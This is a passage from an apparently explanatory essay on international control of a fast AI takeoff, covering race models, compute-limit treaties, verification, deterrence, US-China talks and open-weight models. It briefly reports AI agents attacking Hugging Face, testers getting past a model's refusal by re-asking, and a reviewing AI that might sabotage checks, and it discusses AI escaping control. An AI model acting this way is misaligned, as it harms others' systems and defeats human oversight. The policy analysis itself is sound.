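| **A submits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B submits, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by submitting. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by submitting. A therefore proceeds whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

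Inspection can change the best choice. Suppose B submits, A proceeds in secret, and B discovers this with probability p, early enough to restart its own project. Both states then get 1. Cheating is worth 4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p to A, or 4 − 3p, which is less than 3 when p is above one third. The general condition is

p > (T − R) / (T − P)

where T is the value of cheating without being caught, R is the value of both states submitting, and P is what a cheat gets when caught. If a lasting lead in AI were worth 20 instead of 4, p would have to exceed 17/19, or about 89%. A fast takeoff makes this harder in two ways, because the prize may be enormous and a discovery that comes after the takeoff doesn't count.

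Even with good inspection, A still needs some trust in B, because if A is sure that B will proceed, A does better by proceeding too. When p is 50%, A should submit only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to submit, but when p is 80%, a 12.5% chance is enough.

The numbers also depend on what the governments believe about AI. If A's leaders thought an unreviewed takeoff would probably escape their control, they might value proceeding alone at 2. A would then do best to submit if the other state did, even with no inspectors. Persuading both governments that the danger is real might therefore help as much as better inspection.

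### Can it hurt to know how far ahead a rival is?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a race of this sort in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
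3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
4. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e stands for enmity.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader has an advantage of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The trailing team therefore holds back as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller. If the teams are evenly matched (Δ = 0), both choose zero safety and disaster is certain.

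If no team knows any capability, including its own, the same kind of reasoning gives a safety level of μ/(ne) for n teams, again with a maximum of 1. Setting μ at 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors emphasise a more surprising result, that information also makes it more dangerous. Teams that know the race is close cut their safety because a small cut could decide it. Information makes the race safer when one team is far ahead. For example, with two teams, full enmity and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.5. But close races are common enough to outweigh this benefit.

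The model's result is about knowing how capable a rival is, whereas an inspector mainly needs to know whether a rival has kept its promise. The model also includes no agreement between the teams and nobody who can stop a cheat, and each team chooses only once. The result therefore doesn't show that states should stay ignorant of each other's projects, but it is a good reason for inspectors to report breaches without also publishing how well each country's AI systems perform.

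### A treaty to halt the most dangerous work

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the SIAI is now called. Hibbard had suggested an international inspectorate for AI in 2003, and their draft agreement specifies what one might enforce:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training that takes between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
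- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a monitored facility.
- States must prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- An executive council, which starts with the United States and China as its members, governs the agreement.
- Members put pressure on states that refuse to join through export controls, sanctions and visa bans. They may also disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

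Only the middle band of training runs would get something like a pre-launch review. The rest of the agreement is a ban that could last for decades. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also relies on limits on computing power. It says an ideal agreement might depend on international approval of a "safety case", a developer's structured argument that its system is safe. But it also says the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for this.

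The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Some existing models already exceed it, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations. MIRI's researchers chose a low number because nobody knows how much training a dangerous model needs.

The limit of 16 chips is stricter than it may look. Sixteen H100s running nonstop, at 10^15 operations a second each, would take about a week to do 10^22 operations and about two years to do 10^24. A thousand hidden H100s could do 10^24 in 12 days. They would cost around $31 million at the paper's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, which is very little for a government. The limit therefore works only if inspectors find nearly all the chips.

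New chips are easier to track than existing ones because only a few factories make them. To find existing chips, intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, informers and surprise inspections. Experience so far is mixed. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress that smuggled chips would supply 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third. The United States tightened its rules on both in November 2026. But smugglers evading American export controls now have little to fear from the Chinese government, which under this agreement would have promised to help catch them.

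Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues note that testing a country's public chatbots would miss non-public uses, such as unsafe research. Under the MIRI plan, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips and check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking. Baker and colleagues analyse more than 20 verification methods, including sensors that measure a chip's physical activity to estimate how much computing it has done. They arrange the methods in six layers, so that a state would have to defeat several to cheat.

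University of Oxford researchers concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, although some would need considerable preparation. Long preparation is a serious drawback if a takeoff might begin before it is finished.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their agreement would have large drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They think it could also help authoritarian governments, though less than the present race does. They accept that the political will for it does not exist. They are probably right that the United States and China could get most other countries to join if both were frightened enough, but they rely on future events to persuade those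 two, which is the hardest step.

### Could inspectors detect forbidden research?

Controls on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore examines how governments could check for prohibited AI research, whatever they chose to prohibit. It considers three possible violators: a secret state project, a known and mostly law-abiding company, and a rogue academic.

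Some AI research needs so little computing that other countries could miss it. Scher cites a study of the new techniques used in two recent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed less than eight H100s' worth of computing for about half of them. Eight chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. The MIRI agreement would even allow clusters of eight without monitoring, since its limit is 16. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, and testing them at full scale takes many more chips, which are easier to notice.

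There are also few people to watch. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI. He guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level, but he calls this speculative.

His catalogue has 28 methods: 8 for secret projects, 12 for declared organisations, 5 for declared chips and 3 for preventing the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. He ranks them informally and does not estimate their financial cost. This table lists some of the most important methods.

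| Method | Main costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Few, and little intrusion | Somebody who knows must be willing to talk |
| Ordinary intelligence gathering | Familiar to governments, but intrusive | AI research leaves few physical traces |
| International search warrants | Loss of secrecy and some sovereignty | Local officials may warn the suspects |
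| Signed statements from several employees | Very low | Useless against a highly competent cheat |
| AI review of a company's code | Considerable development work | The company could hide code or trick the reviewing AI |
| Monitoring what models are asked to do | Monitoring of nearly every relevant cluster | Users can disguise forbidden research |
| Review of training runs for new methods | Access to developers' code | Cannot reach a secret data centre |

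The AI reviewer in the fifth row could report only possible breaches, without showing inspectors the company's code. This would protect trade secrets and keep rivals from learning about the company's capabilities, which increases the danger in the race model. But inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code, and that the reviewing AI was hard to fool and wasn't trying to sabotage the check.

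The last row shows how the methods could support each other. Suppose a state discovers a better algorithm in a small secret data centre, then wants to use it in a large training run. The largest data centres are under inspection, so reviewers might notice an unfamiliar method in the code. To avoid detection, the state would have to give up the large run or build a second, much larger secret site.

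Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective at finding secret projects. He cites a US programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to an informant's family.

Large projects are more likely to have a whistleblower. If each person on a project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is about 87% with 200 people, 33% with 40 and 10% with 10. In the first payoff table, cheating became unprofitable only when inspection caught more than a third of cheats, and the chance of a report could be lower than that in a project with fewer than about 40 people. The 1% is invented, but smaller projects would be less likely to have a whistleblower at other rates too. This matters for a fast takeoff because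 AI lets a smaller staff do the same research. Scher writes that once AI can do the research alone, a secret project needs only computing power and no human experts.

One proposal addresses recursive self-improvement directly, by preventing the development of AI that is good at AI research. States could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of research skill. Inspectors would examine the data and test the finished model. But nobody can yet show that a model lacks an ability, since it may do better with further training or different instructions. An agreement also becomes much harder to verify if models that are good at AI research already exist when states sign it, and companies are now building them.

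Scher warns that governments could abuse many of these methods to spy on people or suppress legitimate research. Automating research helps inspectors slightly here, because monitoring AI agents raises fewer such objections than monitoring scientists.

### Missiles and chemical weapons

Supporters of an AI treaty often cite arms control as a precedent. Scher's examples include a fairly successful system for counting nuclear weapons and an inspection power that no country has ever used.

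From SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring by satellite and other technical means. New START also allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, many at short notice, to check the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Missile silos, submarines and bombers are large and few, so both sides could count them. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance much, because each country had more than enough to destroy the other. Even this successful system depended on both sides wanting it. Inspections ran for about nine years until the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

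The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger formal power. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the suspected state cannot refuse. No member has ever requested one. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In 2017 international investigators concluded that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin in an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. A small quantity of chemicals is easy to hide or make again, and a country that demands a search and finds nothing antagonizes the other state and embarrasses itself.

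A huge training run is harder to hide, like a missile silo, because it needs a large building and a great deal of electricity, while research on eight chips is easier to hide, like a chemical weapon. A fast takeoff also removes the margin for error that made missile treaties tolerable, since a single hidden project could matter more than all the projects inspectors had counted.

Countries would also need a way to end a breach once they found it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the question of how they should respond for future research. The MIRI proposal includes penalties, but sanctions can take years to hurt the country they target.

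### Could a leading country promise restraint?

Some writers think the leading country may not have to stop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through strict chip controls and very good security. But other countries might fear what the United States would do with that lead, and might attack to prevent it.

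Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure them. By restraint they mean a decision not to threaten another state's survival, even if AI made this easy. A public promise is the simplest method, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. They describe two reasons why a rival might not believe it:

- **The balance of power may change.** A cost that restrains the United States today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far more powerful. An aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word.
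- **The government may change.** A president can be sincere and still have an aggressive successor, or become more aggressive once domination is possible.

American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival. Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that limit what the United States can do, in addition to its promises. For example, the government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, or change who may authorise military uses of AI. More speculative technology might make an attack difficult or impossible.

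Their best point is that a promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give one country complete dominance, a 50% chance that the United States will get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then destroy its rivals. The combined chance of being destroyed this way is 10%. A promise that cut the 40% to 20% would lower the combined chance to 5%, which might be low enough to make a preventive war seem foolish.

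However, restraint does little to reduce the danger that a review is meant to address. It could reassure China about American intentions, but American promises would not bind an AI that had escaped American control, so China would still have good reason to want an outsider to examine the project.

### Could the threat of sabotage replace an agreement?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can restrain each other without trust. A state that saw another bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the project, perhaps first with a cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would make such a bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think something like it is already the default.

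In the payoff table, sabotage lowers P. If a country caught cheating ends up with −8 instead of 1, inspectors need to catch only one cheat in twelve to make cheating unprofitable. In theory, severe punishment can therefore make up for poor inspection. Sabotage also needs no international body and no consent from the target, an advantage that neither a treaty nor a national review has.

The first difficulty is detection. Satellite images can show a data centre, but it looks much the same from above whether it is serving customers or training a successor model. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign spy service would usually know less than the company itself. False alarms would also be common. If one large foreign project in 20 were really a bid for dominance, and spies raised the alarm about 80% of those and 10% of the others, about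 70% of the alarms would be false.

Critics worry even more about escalation. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on the United States, which has nuclear weapons, so a rival might hesitate to launch one. If nobody believes the rival would strike, its threat won't work as a deterrent. But Patell and Guest point out that a rival might accept the risk of nuclear war if it believed its survival was at stake. They note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors near the high end.

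Deterrence may also be too slow. If a state needed 30 days to notice a takeoff and another 30 to agree on a response, a project that doubled its capability every 30 days would be four times as capable by the time the state attacked. With a doubling every 7 days, it would be about 380 times as capable. Destroying the chips would not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere, so even a successful attack might only delay the project.

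Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise the risk of escalation, and recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond and build data centres away from cities. These precautions are sensible, but a state would still be judging its rival's project alone, in secret and while frightened. The MIRI agreement also allows members to disrupt a project, but under it the target would know the rule in advance, and inspectors could establish whether the target had broken it. Force seems more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a substitute for one.

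### What have the United States and China agreed?

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York, with AI among the main subjects (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington for a summit later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit closed, reported that it had produced no formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an emergency line.

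Both governments then announced a regular dialogue. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two countries would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American announcement called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' texts, explains that Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

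An incident channel could be useful after something like the Hugging Face attack, if one country's agents broke into the other's systems and the break-in looked like a deliberate assault. It would work only for incidents that a government knew about and chose to report.

On 10 November, Bessent went a little further and said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to a pre-launch review. Similar tests would make it easier for each country to understand the other's results. But exchanging methods wouldn't let either country test the other's models, and the exchange would cover only tests before release.

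Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Because the agreement concerns the use of AI in military operations, a military laboratory could still let AI design its own successor.

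Trump's position on wider rules is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations. VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that same week. China's public statements are more favorable to cooperation. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but this doesn't commit China to any particular inspection either.

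UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said that the next session of the US-China AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but by early December there was no clear public account of what it had achieved. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. They could realistically discuss a common list of pre-release tests, which would not require either country to admit an inspector.

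## How does open-source development change who can be controlled?

Once a developer has published a model, nobody can obey an order to withdraw it, so even an inspector with the right to enter every laboratory in the United States and China could not enforce one.

People use the phrase "open-source AI" for three things. A developer may publish a design and the code that implements it. Other people can then build the system, but they still need data, chips and skilled staff. A developer may instead publish a trained model's weights, which gives everyone the finished product, even if the training data and much of the code stay secret. Or many computer owners may pool their machines over the internet to train one model, so that no single company holds all the chips.

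| What is open | Finding the project | Getting access | Reaching a verdict | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and code | Harder, because many groups can start one | Easy for the published part | Easier, because anyone can look for faults | Possible, one project at a time |
| Downloadable weights | Easy for the developer, nearly impossible for every user | Easy | Easier for the original, but not for altered copies | Impossible once copies have spread |
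| Training on many owners' computers | Easy if the group recruits in public, hard if it doesn't | Possible by joining | About as hard as usual | Hard, because nobody controls all the computers |

Openness therefore tends to help outsiders examine a project, while making it harder for them to find every project or to stop one.

### Why can nobody recall a downloaded model?

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses that control, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

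Published weights are files, and a copy can run offline without contacting the developer. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and a government persuades 99.9% of them to delete it, ten people still have copies and can make more.

A model can also become open against its developer's wishes. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted a public link to download the weights. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating. If a thief published the weights of a more dangerous model, its developer and any government would be similarly unable to stop copies from circulating.

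According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. After an open release, the developer can do none of these things for copies that other people run. It can still train the model beforehand to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. In AISI's tests, the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

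An examiner of an open model has to ask what it could do after somebody had removed its safeguards and trained it further for a purpose the developer never considered. For a closed model, it may be enough to show that the safeguards work.

A government would still have some influence after publication, because many users rent access to open models instead of running them on their own machines. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that companies including Amazon, Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks can host them. Ordering those companies to stop hosting a model would cut off a lot of ordinary business use. It would not affect a group using the model for AI research on its own servers, which is the group that matters most in a fast takeoff.

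### Does openness make AI safer?

The idea of an open-source takeoff project is older than the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky. In April 2001, people on the SL4 list were already discussing an open-source "seed AI", meaning a first system built to improve itself. That same month, Adrian Tymes sent a mailing-list message urging Yudkowsky to publish his design notes in enough detail for someone else to build from them. Tymes argued that one person almost never finishes a complex project alone, and thought that writing for others exposes gaps the designer would otherwise miss.

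His example was an online calculator for plasma engines. He spotted errors in it only after posting it, and no reader ever reported any. This supports his point about writing for others, but it is poor evidence that readers will find the mistakes.

In 2008 Hibbard, in *Open Source AI*, made a fuller case with three main arguments.

1. He thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly as it developed, so the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design. Even if somebody produced a proof, it might contain errors, and publication is the best way to find those.
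2. The people who design and pay for superhuman AI are acting on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not. People who act for others are tempted to serve themselves, and transparency is an essential defence against this.
3. An open design would reassure the public that they and the experts they trust had a part in the decision, which would make the politics more cooperative.

He added, as an anecdote, that his own open-source graphics programs had brought out the best in the people who used them.

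Ordinary software gives mixed evidence on the first argument. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used open-source encryption program, went unreported for about two years until 2014, though anyone could have read the code. But in 2024, a Microsoft engineer investigated why his logins were half a second slow and found that somebody had hidden a back door in an open-source compression tool called xz. He could trace the cause because the code was public, and he found it when the compromised version had been out for only about five weeks.

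AI models are harder to check in this way than the programs Hibbard had in mind. People can read a design written as code, but most of what a modern model does depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Publishing those numbers lets independent researchers experiment on the model's internal workings, and AISI says some of its own safety research needs such access. But the many people who can test an open model may still not understand it.

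Hibbard saw that openness might also help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AI. He proposed that benign and competent people should build better AI first, and that their systems should then stop the harmful ones. He did not think secrecy would work for AI as it arguably had for nuclear weapons. Rulers have good reasons not to use a weapon that only destroys, but a small group could use superhuman AI to make itself richer and more powerful.

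When he addressed the danger of misuse, he assumed progress would be gradual, as he had in his 2003 plan. He thought democratic governments might have years or even decades after the first human-level AI to win a race based on an open design.

Without that assumption, the reply mostly fails. If a harmful system can pull far ahead within weeks, friendly systems may have no time to contain it. Publishing the design would also have removed one of the few advantages the government had over its rivals, leaving only its larger supply of chips. Hibbard's case for finding errors before launch still holds, because people can do that however fast the takeoff is, and so does his worry about a small group acting for itself. But both support outside examination more than open source, because a government could let independent people examine a design without giving it to everyone.

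Goertzel and Pitt (2012), who were building the open-source system OpenCog, wrote in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that openness was "probably preferable", but admitted that nobody could weigh the arguments rigorously. They distrusted self-appointed elites, even well-meaning ones. They also considered secrecy unreliable protection, because outsiders might seize a closed project by force, its leaders might be corrupted, or a member might defect.

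They answered the fear of terrorists by observing that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorist groups rarely use it. They explained that people in such groups seldom have the skill to turn published knowledge into a working system. This was a good argument in 2012, but AI can now supply some of that skill. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the open model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks in October 2026, at roughly $1,000 each. Users had not yet received the fixes. Openness hurt the defenders in two ways, because anyone could read the fixes and anyone could run the model that exploited them.

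Goertzel and Pitt also considered a community of AI systems that have similar ethics and correct any member that goes wrong. They conceded that this is "no protection" against a member that takes off suddenly and changes its values at the same time. The others might still resist that member if it had trouble taking over their computers, but that depends on how quickly it takes off. Goertzel and Pitt therefore recommended that the early stages of self-improvement happen slowly, with many people involved. They didn't say who would make a project slow down, and they thought monitoring would be "next to impossible" once the value of human-level AI had become obvious.

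### How far behind are open models?

The best closed models are more capable than the best open ones, so an enforcer gets some warning of what will soon be available to everyone. Measurements of the gap differ, partly because they use different tests.

| Published | What the test covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General capability | about 3 months |
| December 2025, AISI | General capability, using outside data | 4–8 months |
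| May 2026, Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026, AISI | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the December figure and found that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. The May figure is an average for models since January 2026. Epoch AI also expresses it as 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

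In its July study, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In these tests, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models had been 6 to 10 months behind in most of AISI's 2025 tests. They also cost less to run. One attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with the Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model performed worse.

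CAISI, the US testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI thinks its tests may slightly underestimate open models, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them. It also warns that its results don't show whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The gap on cyberattacks in October was near the top of AISI's July range, but the two groups used different tests, so this is weak evidence that the gap has started to widen.

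The gap limits what an enforcer gains by stopping a closed model. If examiners blocked one today and the general gap stayed at four months, a model of similar ability might be available for anyone to download by spring. Examiners could perhaps delay this a little by also blocking internal use and sales, because followers often train on leading models' answers and could not do so without access to the model. A longer delay would require the open developers to stop too.

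A four-month delay also leaves a larger gap in capability during a takeoff. When capability doubles every 120 days, a model four months behind is about half as capable as the leader. When it doubles every 30 days, the same model is about a sixteenth as capable. The leader would be much further ahead of everyone else, though publicly downloadable models would also be improving much faster than they do now.

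### How quickly does a compute threshold wear out?

California and the proposed FRONTIER Act use a training threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models to cover. Such a threshold assumes that dangerous abilities need a lot of computing power. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less. If the computing power needed falls r times a year, the time it takes to fall k times is

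t = log k ÷ log r

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that r was about 3 for language models. A later study by Ho and others, which combined results from many tests, put it closer to 6. Aaron Scher of MIRI estimated 16 to 60 in a quick analysis in late 2025, but he was measuring how fast followers catch up with an ability that somebody else has already shown. Catching up is easier than reaching the ability first, partly because followers can learn from the leading model's answers. Scher's measure is closer to what a regulator needs to know, since a threshold is meant to keep a known ability under control.

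The next table starts from an ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today. Its last column shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips, running nonstop at full speed, would take to reach the same ability starting two years from now.

| Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall | Operations needed after two years | Time needed by 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 22 years |
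| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.5 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |

MIRI's proposed treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the two lower rates, that limit would remain effective for years. After two years at the highest rate, 16 H100s could achieve in about three weeks what takes 10^26 operations today. Nobody knows whether any of these rates will last, and the highest comes from a short period in which many companies were catching up at once.

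Actual models show the same problem. In Epoch's figures, the open model Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 on the capabilities index in January 2026 after about 5.8 × 10^24 training operations. Grok 4, a closed model released by Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025, scored 147.4 after perhaps 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 took some 86 times as much computing power to reach similar capability, so a threshold of 10^26 would cover it but miss Kimi K2.5. Epoch calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used more computing power than it needed, so this pair shouldn't be used to measure the yearly rate.

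Legislators can lower a threshold every year, but it then applies to more developers, many of them harmless. They can also use test scores, as Hassabis suggests for his standards body, but nobody can test a model until it has been trained. The developer of an open model would also have to bring it to the examiners before publishing it.

### Can strangers train a model together?

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different examples and combine their results after every step. Data centre connections are fast enough for this, but home and office internet connections are far too slow. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results.

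In 2024, a company called Prime Intellect used a version of this to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. The sites combined their results only once every 100 steps and sent one byte per parameter instead of four, so each exchange was about 10 gigabytes. The ordinary method would have needed 4,000 gigabytes over the same 100 steps. Thirty contributors took part, and up to 14 sites on three continents worked at once. A typical site had eight H100s, so inspectors looking for groups of more than 16 H100s could have missed every site.

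Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters, is among the largest trained this way. Its contributors joined over the internet without needing anyone's permission. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion words or word parts. A common rule of thumb multiplies that number by the number of parameters and then by six, which gives an estimate of about 5 × 10^23 operations for the training. That is roughly a twelfth of the figure for Kimi K2.5 and a two-hundredth of California's threshold.

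Larger models are harder to train across multiple sites because each site normally needs enough memory for a full copy. Training often takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs around 16,000 gigabytes at every site, which is the memory of 200 H100s. Sites of that size are much easier to detect. Researchers are working on ways to split one model between sites, which could remove the need for a full copy at each.

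Goertzel and Pitt suggested running OpenCog on volunteers' computers. They worried that someone might feed it knowledge meant to corrupt it, and hoped the network could grow so large that no one person could take over enough of it to do so. But a regulator would also find such a network hard to shut down.

An open-source project spread across many owners' computers may be easier to find than to stop. It has to advertise to recruit strangers, and an inspector can join like anyone else, but it has no single owner who can be ordered to shut it down. Bitcoin mining is spread across many owners' computers in the same way. When China banned it in 2021, the network's total computing power fell by about half within weeks. It recovered by the end of the year as miners moved to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, while some continued secretly in China. This suggests that a ban in one large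 country could interrupt an open-source AI project for months, but that ending it would probably require support from most other countries.

A company that trains one model across several of its own data centres can still obey an order, so it does not raise this difficulty.

### Could a small group lead a takeoff?

Even if anyone can download last spring's best model, a takeoff at the frontier may still need vast data centres, because AI research takes computing power both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. A group with a thousandth of a leading company's chips can run about a thousandth as many copies of the same model and a thousandth as many experiments. If so, open release increases the number of people who can follow a takeoff more than the number who can lead one. An enforcer could concentrate on the few companies with enough chips and use the months before others caught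 up to prepare.

I. J. Good's loop does not strictly depend on a project's size, though. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues give for progress to keep accelerating does not include the amount of computing power. If that condition held, a small group's progress could accelerate too, from a lower starting point and at a slower pace. This would matter most if the large companies had stopped. If a government halted all five frontier developers but left open models alone, somebody much harder to find might reach the same point a year or two later.

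A small group could also make the unexpected discovery that Goertzel described in 2003, and might then need fewer chips. Developers who trail the leader can also do serious harm. If a system that can escape human control becomes available to everyone six months after it first appears, thousands of people can then make the mistake that the first developer avoided.

### How do the laws treat open models?

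On 4 August 2026 the White House showed leading AI companies its framework for voluntary reviews. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the next day that open models would be exempt, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specified that the exemption applied to open-weight models made by US companies. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relied on American reports, the review is meant for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Officials might review an exempt open model later if its abilities jumped.

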